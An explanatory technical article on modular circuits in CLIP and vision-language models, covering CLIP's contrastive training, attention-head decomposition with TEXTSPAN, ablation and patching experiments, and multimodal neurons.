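# Modular circuits in CLIP and other vision-language models: how visual and linguistic mechanisms interact

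## CLIP, vision-language models and what counts as a modular circuit

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021. The half of CLIP that handles pictures has since become a common component of vision-language models (VLMs), which take a picture and a question and answer in sentences. Designers do not assign one part of either kind of model to colour, another to shape and another to written words. Any division of labour is a by-product of training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers at once. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have found parts of these models that respond mainly to textures, places or letters. It is harder to settle whether these parts are modules, partly because people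 mean different things by the word.

### How CLIP scores a picture against a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks that run separately. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

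Here $I$ is the image, $t$ is the text, and the two $M$s are the encoders. The score doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers trained both encoders on 400 million images with their captions. The task was to predict which caption goes with which image. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, scale every vector to length one, and write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$. The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal of an $N \times N$ grid, and all the other cells hold mismatches. The contrastive loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is then

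$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns during training, sets how strongly differences in cosine affect these probabilities. The loss depends only on relative scores, so adding the same amount to every cosine would leave it unchanged. A caption's vector has to be closer to its own image's vector than to those of the other images, but the two can still be far apart.

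The trained model can sort pictures into categories without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) measured 75% accuracy for a mid-sized open version of CLIP on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories.

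### The vision transformer and its residual stream

CLIP's image encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the vision transformer is much easier to decompose. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying the existing transformer architecture for text to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The CLIP model ViT-L/14 uses 14-pixel patches and 224 × 224 pixel images, so it has 256 patches per image.

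A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, or token, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the sequence. Before training, these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional arrangement of the patches, so the network has to learn every spatial relation from data. The network also uses a class token, which does not represent a patch and starts out the same for every picture. Another linear map takes this token's final state into the space that CLIP's two encoders share, and the result is the picture's vector.

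The tokens pass through a stack of layers (24 in the "Large" size), each with two stages. The first stage, attention, has several heads working in parallel (16 per layer in the Large size). For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, takes the weighted average of their vectors, multiplies the result by its own matrix and adds it to the token's vector. The second stage is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose hidden units people usually call "neurons". The MLP processes each token separately, so one part of the picture can affect another only through the attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information between tokens as the basic function of a head.

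Both stages add their output to what is already there. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing, but every layer takes its input from it and writes its output back. If $Z^{l}$ is the state of all the tokens after layer $l$, and MSA stands for the attention stage, then, leaving aside a normalisation step,

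$$\hat{Z}^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})+\hat{Z}^{l}$$

Each layer of CLIP's image encoder adds its output to a running sum, so Gandelsman and colleagues could write the image vector as the starting class token plus one term for each attention layer and one for each MLP. They then split the attention terms by head and image patch. Each term lies in the space that images share with text, so researchers can compare a single head's contribution with a sentence.

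Two features of this architecture make modules hard to find. First, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A function may therefore occupy a direction that spans many coordinates. Second, after a few layers of attention, a patch's token may hold information from anywhere in the image. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which tokens in the image encoders of VLMs have a causal effect on the answer, and many of the strongest lay outside the region that the question was about. Researchers therefore need to check what a token contains rather than infer it from the token's position.

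### How a vision-language model joins the two

A typical VLM consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, called the language backbone. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), shows this design in its simplest form, with CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder and the chat model Vicuna as the backbone. The encoder produces a grid of features $Z_v$, one for each image patch. The projector multiplies these features by a learned matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, to produce visual tokens, which are vectors of the same size as Vicuna's word embeddings. Vicuna takes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and generates an answer word by word.

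Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images, with the image encoder and language model frozen. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses, keeping the encoder frozen. LLaVA therefore uses CLIP's image encoder unaltered, so whatever researchers learn about the internals of CLIP's encoder applies directly to LLaVA's.

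That is not true of every VLM. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), which treats LLaVA as the minimal template for VLMs, describes the projector as a small MLP instead of a single matrix. Other models use an encoder from SigLIP, which is related to CLIP but trained with a different loss, and the Qwen models use their own vision transformers. A few recent VLMs have no image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL among them, and finds that an encoder helps mostly with layout, especially with reading text in images. Other designs, such as Flamingo's, feed image information into the language model through extra attention layers. Most circuit research is on the three-piece design.

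CLIP and a VLM differ most in where visual and linguistic information interact. CLIP's two encoders exchange no information before their outputs are compared. An image gets the same vector whatever caption it is paired with, so language can influence how CLIP represents images only by shaping the encoder's weights during training. In a VLM's backbone, visual and text tokens pass through every layer together, and every attention head can move information from one kind to the other, in a direction that depends on the order of the tokens. Whether the text changes the representation of the image is therefore an open question for a VLM.

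The separation between vision and language also differs in the two cases. It is built into CLIP's architecture, while a VLM's backbone has no built-in division, so any separation there must have come from training. However, architecture alone is a poor guide to function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes experiments that varied the degree of structural separation between two halves of small networks, and the halves worked as independent functional units only when the separation was extreme.

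### Circuits, and three ways of being modular

The word "circuit" in its present sense comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. For them a circuit is a "computational subgraph" of the network: a set of features, such as "curve at this angle", together with the weights that connect them. They could follow neurons for simple lines and early curves feeding into neurons for full curves, and those into neurons for circles and spirals, by inspecting the weights. They also ran into the main obstacle to this way of working. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and when such polysemantic neurons connect to one another the weights between them are very hard to interpret. (Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, are one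 attempt at a remedy.)

Work on VLMs mostly uses a more causal definition. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a minimal set of connected components that carries out a particular task, where a component is an attention head or an MLP neuron at a particular token position. They score components by their effect on the answer, keep the highest-scoring ones, and measure the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is removed. A circuit in this sense is specific to a task and a set of prompts. The definition allows the same head to appear in the circuits for counting, arithmetic and naming landmarks, so finding a circuit does not establish that the model has a module for the task.

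*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes its definition of modularity from neuroscience. A system shows functional specialisation if a function consistently recruits only one portion of it, and the system is modular if that specialisation is very pronounced. This definition puts modularity on a single scale. It seems better to distinguish three properties, since evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

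A part is specialised if it responds mainly to one kind of property. For example, a head's output might vary with texture and hardly with anything else. Specialisation is the easiest of the three to observe, because it only requires running the model on many inputs and recording how the part responds.

A part is separable if removing it harms one function and leaves the others largely intact. Neuroscientists call the strict form a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function 1 but spares function 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that this is the proper standard for modularity and that selective responses are only a stand-in for it.

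Their own experiments show a case where specialisation is a poor stand-in for separability. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, on eleven small cognitive tasks. One task requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks of one type, about 30% of the units were specialised for one of these two tasks. But when they assigned units to tasks by selectivity and removed each group, the networks scored 0.00 on an index of double dissociation, because the damage to other tasks far outweighed the selective damage.

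When Saha and colleagues searched for a rotation of the network's coordinates and removed whole subspaces instead of single units, the index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear maps. This suggests that the networks did have separate mechanisms, but that these were not aligned with single units, as one would expect given that a residual stream has no preferred axes. They report a similar split between content and style in pretrained vision models, but the evidence is weaker because they scored the subspaces by whether an image's nearest neighbours shared its content or its style, not by whether removing a subspace selectively damaged a task.

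Interchangeability means that a part of one circuit can replace its counterpart in another without loss of performance. Nikankin and colleagues use it to compare the circuits for the same task, such as counting objects, when it is posed with a picture and when it is posed in text. They replace the part of one circuit that handles the question with its counterpart from the other, then measure how well the resulting circuit works. Two parts can be interchangeable even if they share very few components, because the test concerns what the parts do, not which heads or neurons do it. Interchangeability also counts, in a way, against specialisation, since a part that works equally well for pictures and text isn't specific to either.

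### Four ways of testing a part

All the methods below require access to a model's internal activity, and most also require changing it. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from CLIP encoders and from open VLMs with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, which are small compared with the largest current systems.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measures the effect on performance. It can show that a component matters to a task, but a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the component is unimportant. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contribution of every MLP to CLIP's picture vector with its average, the accuracy of the Large model fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The MLPs could still matter, because their output reached the later attention heads as before. A drop may also be small because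 other heads do the same work. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of heads that help language models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, found that ablating such heads did about thirty times more damage in a model of 14 million parameters than in one of 410 million, which has sixteen times as many heads.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the number of legs on an animal, from a model's internal activity. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible probe may even compute the property itself from simpler features. For example, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the picture barely affected a VLM's answer, yet linear probes on the image encoders of six VLMs still distinguished the altered pictures from the originals with 72 to 79%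 accuracy. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used doctored pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. When the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a probe on a middle layer had assigned more than half its probability to the true count in 50% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 63% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

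Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues did this with the smaller Qwen model, copying the state of the last prompt token from the run on a doctored picture into the run on the normal one. Copies from the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The effect more than tripled at layer 27, about three quarters of the way up, and nearly all of the increase came from that layer's attention stage. So the count that a probe could find at this position in the middle layers had little effect on the answer there. The experiment doesn't show what the other positions contributed, since later attention heads could still read the normal picture's information from the visual tokens, which were not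 patched. The choice of inputs also matters, because patching can detect only components that respond to what differs between them.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. They often compute it by averaging the activations over inputs that have some property and subtracting the average over matched inputs that lack it, then add a multiple of the difference. If the answers shift as expected, adding the direction is enough to change the behaviour. This doesn't show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, because a large addition can produce activations that no real image would. Showing separability would also require measuring performance on unrelated tasks with the same vector added, and comparing the result with the effect of a random direction of the same length.

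## Attention heads in CLIP that track objects, textures, colours and places

CLIP's image encoder is a good place to apply these tests, because the vector it produces for a picture is a sum of contributions from its parts. In 2023 Gandelsman and colleagues used this fact to measure what each attention head adds to the vector and to describe the addition in words. Much of the later work on CLIP's heads either builds on their method or tests it. They studied three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. Their most detailed results are for the Large size, ViT-L/14, which has 384 heads in all. (The numbering of both layers and heads starts at 0.)

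### Splitting the picture's vector by layer, head and patch

Let $P$ be the linear map that takes the class token's final state into the space shared with text, and let the subscript "cls" pick out the class token. Every layer adds its output to that token, so the picture's vector is

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}$$

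The attention terms split further, into one term for each of a layer's $H$ heads and each token that the head reads:

$$P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the state of token $i$ before layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's matrix. Token 0 is the class token and the other $N$ are image patches. Each $c_{i,l,h}$ is one head's contribution from one patch. Summing these terms over all patches gives the head's total contribution, and summing them over all heads and layers gives the patch's total contribution.

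All of these vectors lie in the shared space, so we can take the dot product of each with any caption's vector, and these dot products add up to the dot product for the whole picture. Dividing by the lengths of the full picture and caption vectors gives the cosine. The picture vector's length is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest. The only complication is a normalisation step before $P$, whose scaling factor depends on all the contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues record this factor while the model processes the picture and treat it as a constant.

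Suppose the shared space has two dimensions, the caption "a landbird" has the vector (1, 0) and "a waterbird" has (0, 1). The picture shows a landbird in front of a lake and is divided into two patches. The encoder has two heads, one sensitive to the bird's shape and one to the place.

| | Bird patch | Lake patch | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape head | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2) |
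| Place head | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.0, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| Patch's total | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.9) |

The picture's vector is (0.7, 0.9), so "waterbird" wrongly wins by 0.2. The shape head favours "landbird" by 0.4, but the place head favours "waterbird" by 0.6, all of it from the lake patch. If we replace the place head's contribution with its average over many pictures, say (0.4, 0.4), the vector becomes (1.0, 0.6) and "landbird" wins. This is called mean ablation, and Gandelsman and colleagues later use it in the same way on real pictures of birds.

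### Which parts contribute directly

Replacing the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point in the Large model and by no more than 3.2 points in the other two sizes. Doing the same to the attention layers, from the first upwards, had little effect until the last four layers, when accuracy fell sharply. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore limited their analysis of ViT-L to the 64 heads in layers 20 to 23.

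Both results concern only direct effects. The first twenty layers may perform essential computation that affects the output through the late heads, but the decomposition attributes all of that effect to the late heads.

ImageNet is also a favourable case for leaving out the MLPs. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) kept only the attention heads' contributions in the Large OpenCLIP model and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy over ten other datasets fell from 70% to 62%, and accuracy on SUN397, a collection of scenes, fell from 74% to 59%. Some of the extra loss may come from using zeros instead of averages, but the MLPs' direct contribution clearly matters on some datasets.

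Some heads are much more useful than others. Basile and colleagues ranked them by how closely each head's output correlated with the full output, and kept the top 5%, about 19 of the 384. These alone reached 71% on the ten datasets, slightly above the intact model, while random sets of the same size reached 33%. A few heads evidently provide most of the information needed for classification, and some of the others reduce performance.

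Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, looked for heads of this second kind. They suppressed the 144 heads of a Base-sized Chinese CLIP model one at a time, by shrinking the attention that each head pays to image patches. The change carries through to later layers, so the measured effects include indirect ones. Suppressing a single head could raise the average recall in finding the right picture for a caption from 79.9% to 81.1%. They also used ordinary photographs to choose a set of heads to suppress together. On a broader benchmark, suppressing this set improved retrieval of natural images but lowered the average score on non-natural images from 17.1% to 14.6%, so heads that interfere with retrieving one kind of picture may help with another.

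### Labelling a head with sentences

A head's contribution is a list of several hundred numbers, which is hard to interpret as it stands. TEXTSPAN, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues devised, looks for a short list of sentences whose directions account for most of the variation in a head's output. If $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the head's contributions for $K$ pictures and $c_{\text{avg}}$ is their average, a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ explains the variance

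$$V(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\right\rVert^{2}$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the sentences' vectors. No formula gives the best set directly, so the algorithm builds it greedily:

1. Stack the head's outputs as the rows of a matrix $C$. Encode a large pool of candidate sentences, project their vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $R$.
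2. Compute $RC^{T}$. Each row now holds one sentence's dot products with the head's output for every picture.
3. Choose the sentence whose row has the highest variance.
4. Subtract from every row of $C$ and $R$ the part that lies along the chosen sentence's direction.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after choosing $m$ sentences.

Step 4 keeps the list from filling with near-synonyms. Once the algorithm has chosen a sentence about red, most of the variation that "scarlet" could explain is gone. Basile and colleagues point out that the procedure is nearly the same as Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm.

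A person then reads the top sentences and names the property they share. The table gives some examples from ViT-L, with the sentences shortened.

| Layer and head | Top sentences | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 0 | pointillism; woven baskets; barcodes | texture |
| 22, 1 | a semicircular arch; a triangle; an oval | shape |
| 22, 11 | charcoal grey; sepia; a white backdrop | colour |
| 23, 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | counting |
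| 21, 11 | Arizona; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | place |
| 22, 3 | legs; a jacket; a helmet | objects |
| 20, 2 | a police car; Laos; an alpine chalet | none clear |

(Another head in layer 22 responds to written letters, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists later work that also found letter-reading heads in the late layers.)

Many heads have no clear role, like the one in the last row of the table. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right sentences to describe it, or several heads may have a role only when taken together. Several heads can also share a clear property. Colours top the lists for several heads in layers 21 and 22, and places top the lists for many more.

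The contents of the pool affect the clear cases too. Most of its 3,498 sentences came from a general request to ChatGPT for descriptions of images. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked for more sentences about the patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head can only get a label that is in the pool, and having many colour sentences there makes it easier for a head's top five to be all about colour.

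To test whether the sentences capture what the heads do, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each of the 64 heads' contributions with its projection onto 60 sentences, and everything else with its average. The model still classified ImageNet with 72.77% accuracy, against 75.25% for the intact model. This is limited evidence for the labels, because each head in this model can write along only 64 independent directions (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026, *From Weights to Concepts*), and almost any 60 distinct directions within that space would cover most of it. The comparison between pools is better evidence. At every list length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did.

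### Do the labels describe what the heads respond to?

If a head tracks colour, pictures for which it makes similar contributions should have similar colours. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked pictures by the similarity of a single head's contributions. For one picture, ranking by the colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while ranking by the counting head returned pictures containing two objects. These are selected examples and don't measure a success rate, but they don't depend on the sentence pool.

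Basile and colleagues tested whether a head keeps its role when the pictures change. They compared each head's main directions of variation on ImageNet with those on other datasets, including satellite photographs, sketches, street signs and random noise. In the early layers, the directions were almost the same across datasets. In the late layers, only a few heads stood out for any one dataset, usually for understandable reasons. For example, a head whose sentences concern the seasons stood out on datasets with a lot of scenery, and a head for shades of grey behaved very differently on sketches than on ImageNet.

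The "counting" head stood out on two datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, where the pictures differ in which numeral they show. Its top sentences describe both groups of people and numerals. The label alone doesn't show whether the head tracks number in any form or combines two functions that English describes with the same words.

Head 1 of layer 23 also stood out on the digit datasets, but Basile and colleagues did not count it as specific to digits because it stood out on the random noise they used for comparison too.

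A quite different test uses no pictures at all. Gentile and colleagues took each head's matrix $W_{VO}$ and split it by singular value decomposition,

$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{T}$$

which breaks the head into 64 separate channels. Each channel reads along one direction (a column of $U$), multiplies by a strength (an entry of $\Sigma$) and writes along another direction (a column of $V$). They then described each writing direction as a combination of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large public list of everyday concepts, using an algorithm that favours concepts related to one another.

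The results agree well with the earlier labels. The strongest channel of the seasons head matched concepts such as winter clothing and bare trees. In head 4 of layer 20, where TEXTSPAN had found sentences about pairs and trios of people, the strongest channel matched "two girls" and "comedy duos". Since this method uses neither ImageNet nor the ChatGPT sentences, those labels are probably not artefacts of either, though both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder to supply the words. The method also shows that a single label per head is coarse. One channel of a place head matched beaches and southern California, and the strongest channel of a colour head matched reds.

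### Which patches a caption depends on

Summing the same terms by patch instead of by head gives a map of the image. For a caption $t$, the score of patch $i$ is the dot product of $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ with the heads' total contribution from that patch. High-scoring patches should show what the caption describes. The class token also attends to itself, and that contribution can't be assigned to any patch, but replacing it with its average lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L only from 75.25% to 74.38%.

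Gandelsman and colleagues applied a threshold to the maps to outline objects, and tested the results on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines. The maps correctly labelled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six existing methods that explain a model's output with heatmaps. Their mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

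This result is somewhat surprising because after twenty layers of attention, a patch's token could hold information from anywhere in the picture. For object identity, the tokens that late heads read still seem to describe mostly their own patches. The two ways of splitting the vector can also be combined. In a picture of Paris, the patches that contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" through one place head were those showing the Eiffel Tower.

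### Removing the place heads

The best-known test of separability, as opposed to specialisation, uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP tends to make mistakes when the bird and background don't match, so the usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

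Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads that TEXTSPAN had linked to places and replaced only their direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on landbirds over water, the worst group, and from 66.2% to 77.8% on waterbirds over land. Accuracy changed by one point or less on the two groups whose birds matched their backgrounds. This is close to what we would expect if the place heads were separable from whatever identifies the bird.

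Removing ten random heads as a control raised worst-group accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so about 15 of the 25 points gained by removing the place heads are specific to those heads. The gains were much smaller in the other two models. In the Base model, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% when random heads were removed. In ViT-H, the largest model, it rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

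Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, and Gentile and colleagues later repeated the test. Both teams found a large gain in ViT-L, though smaller than the original.

| ViT-L, worst-group accuracy | Intact | Place heads removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% (heads, best of five) |
| Gentile and colleagues | 47.9% | 68.0% | 45.1% (single channels, average of five) |
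| Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 61.8% | – |

Gentile and colleagues got a slightly better result, 70.6%, by removing only the channels that matched background concepts and keeping the rest of each head. So place heads appear to contain some information that helps classify birds.

Yeo and colleagues also tried the TEXTSPAN ablation on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal on backgrounds that tend to mislead CLIP. It lowered accuracy in all three model sizes, from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L. Telling 45 animals apart is harder than telling two groups of birds apart, and may use information in the place heads that the easier task doesn't need. Whatever the reason, a good result on Waterbirds does not establish that place heads are separable in general.

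Yeo and colleagues raise a further doubt about what such heads represent. Using only pictures where bird and background didn't match, they compared the heads' contributions when the model was wrong with those when it was right, and found the heads that push towards the wrong bird. They then repeated the comparison with the background as the classification target and found a different set of heads. Removing this second set impaired background classification much more than removing the first. They conclude that the first set links the background to a kind of bird, while the second represents the background itself. Someone reading TEXTSPAN's sentences would probably label both sets "place". In the same analysis for gender and occupation, the two sets of heads were the same.

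### How consistent the labels are

Labels that depend on one person's reading are hard to compare across models. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT assign the labels instead, guided by five hand-labelled examples. They also defined two scores for a whole model. The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads share a label, so it is 0 if every head has its own label. The association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the top five sentences fit the label.

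Larger models did better on both entanglement and association. Entanglement, where lower is better, was about 0.35 in two Large models and 0.44 to 0.54 in four Base models. Association, where higher is better, was 0.45 and 0.56 in the Large models and 0.15 to 0.44 in the Base models. Even in the best model, the label fitted most of the sentences for only a little over half of the late heads. The entanglement score also depends on how broad the labels are, since "locations" will cover more heads than "beaches".

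In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) then gave each head a Concept Consistency Score, the number of its top five sentences that fit its label. A sentence counts only if three different language models all agree that it fits. In six CLIP models, between 17% and 33% of the late heads scored the full five. Disabling these heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred categories, from 68.2% to 51.7%, while disabling the heads that scored 0 or 1 cut it only to 65.4%.

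That comparison is partly unfair because the groups differ in size. The Large OpenCLIP model has 21 heads with a score of 5 and only three with a score of 0 or 1. Disabling an equal number of random heads from outside the consistent group is a better control. This also did less damage than disabling the consistent heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

The same experiments come closer to a double dissociation than Waterbirds does. When Madasu and colleagues disabled only the consistent place heads in ViT-B/16, accuracy at guessing the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1%, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The evidence for object heads is much weaker. In a ViT-B/32 model, disabling them lowered the score on a test of recognising everyday objects by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for place heads and 0.4 for colour heads.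 But object heads were the largest of the three groups in both ViT-B/32 models, so some of this difference may reflect the number of heads removed.

Madasu and colleagues argue that consistent heads also carry social bias. They gave the models neutral prompts such as "A photo of" followed by an occupation, and measured how much the top-ranked faces over-represented one group. Disabling the consistent heads reduced the skew by gender in all six models and the skew by race in five, in some cases by less than a point. Some of the reduction could come from the models getting worse at matching pictures with text in general, which also happens when these heads are disabled. They don't report the effect of disabling random heads on this measure. Yeo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they removed heads that TEXTSPAN's sentences linked to gender, the gap in accuracy between men and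 women for the ten most biased occupations fell from 54.7 to 42.7 points in ViT-L.

### Image encoders other than CLIP's

The decomposition works for any network whose output is a sum of contributions from its parts, but the labels require a text encoder that shares an embedding space with the images. For CLIP's convolutional encoders, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the image embedding into contributions from neuron-head pairs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes Head Pursuit, which is related to TEXTSPAN but uses the output vocabulary of a language model or VLM instead of CLIP's text encoder.

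Vision models trained without captions have neither. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, dealt with this by learning a translation. They split a model's output into contributions $c_i$ from its heads and MLPs, then trained a separate linear map $f_i$ for each one, so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same picture:

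$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{T}f_i-I\rVert_F$$

The first term rewards a good match in direction. The second pushes each map towards a pure rotation, which can't make a minor feature of a component look like its main one.

The translation is rough. DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, has its own vector for each category, so the researchers could label its components directly and compare those labels with the ones they got after translation. On average, 18.5% of a component's ten labels after translation exactly matched the direct ones. With a single map for all components, 8% matched.

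With that caution, the other models look less modular than CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the direct contributions of layers one after another, starting from the last. In CLIP and in DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of pictures without labels or captions, accuracy on ImageNet dropped to zero within a few layers. In four models trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been removed, which suggests that many layers carry the same information. In the larger Swin and MaxViT models, single components didn't respond strongly to any of the properties tested, such as colour or location, but groups of components did. The researchers therefore scored every component for its importance to every property instead of assigning each component one role.

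## Neurons and sparse features inside CLIP's image encoder

The Large OpenCLIP model can recognise many more things than it has heads (384). Each head therefore has to represent many concepts, which may be why so many heads have no clear label. MLP neurons are a finer unit. Even the Base-sized ViT-B/32 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, compared with 12 heads per layer.

### Multimodal neurons

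Researchers studied CLIP's neurons before its attention heads. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) described neurons in a convolutional (ResNet) version of CLIP that respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing and writing. The best-known one responds to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing. The researchers compared it to a human neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

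Goh and colleagues interpreted neurons in the CLIP model RN50x4 in two ways. They looked at the pictures in a large dataset that activate a neuron most, and they adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary image to increase the neuron's activation. They found most of the model's neurons easy to interpret, according to *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the research. The model had neurons for regions of the world, facial expressions, art styles and famous people. But both methods show what a neuron does at its most active, and Goh and colleagues noticed that some neurons behave differently at medium activations.

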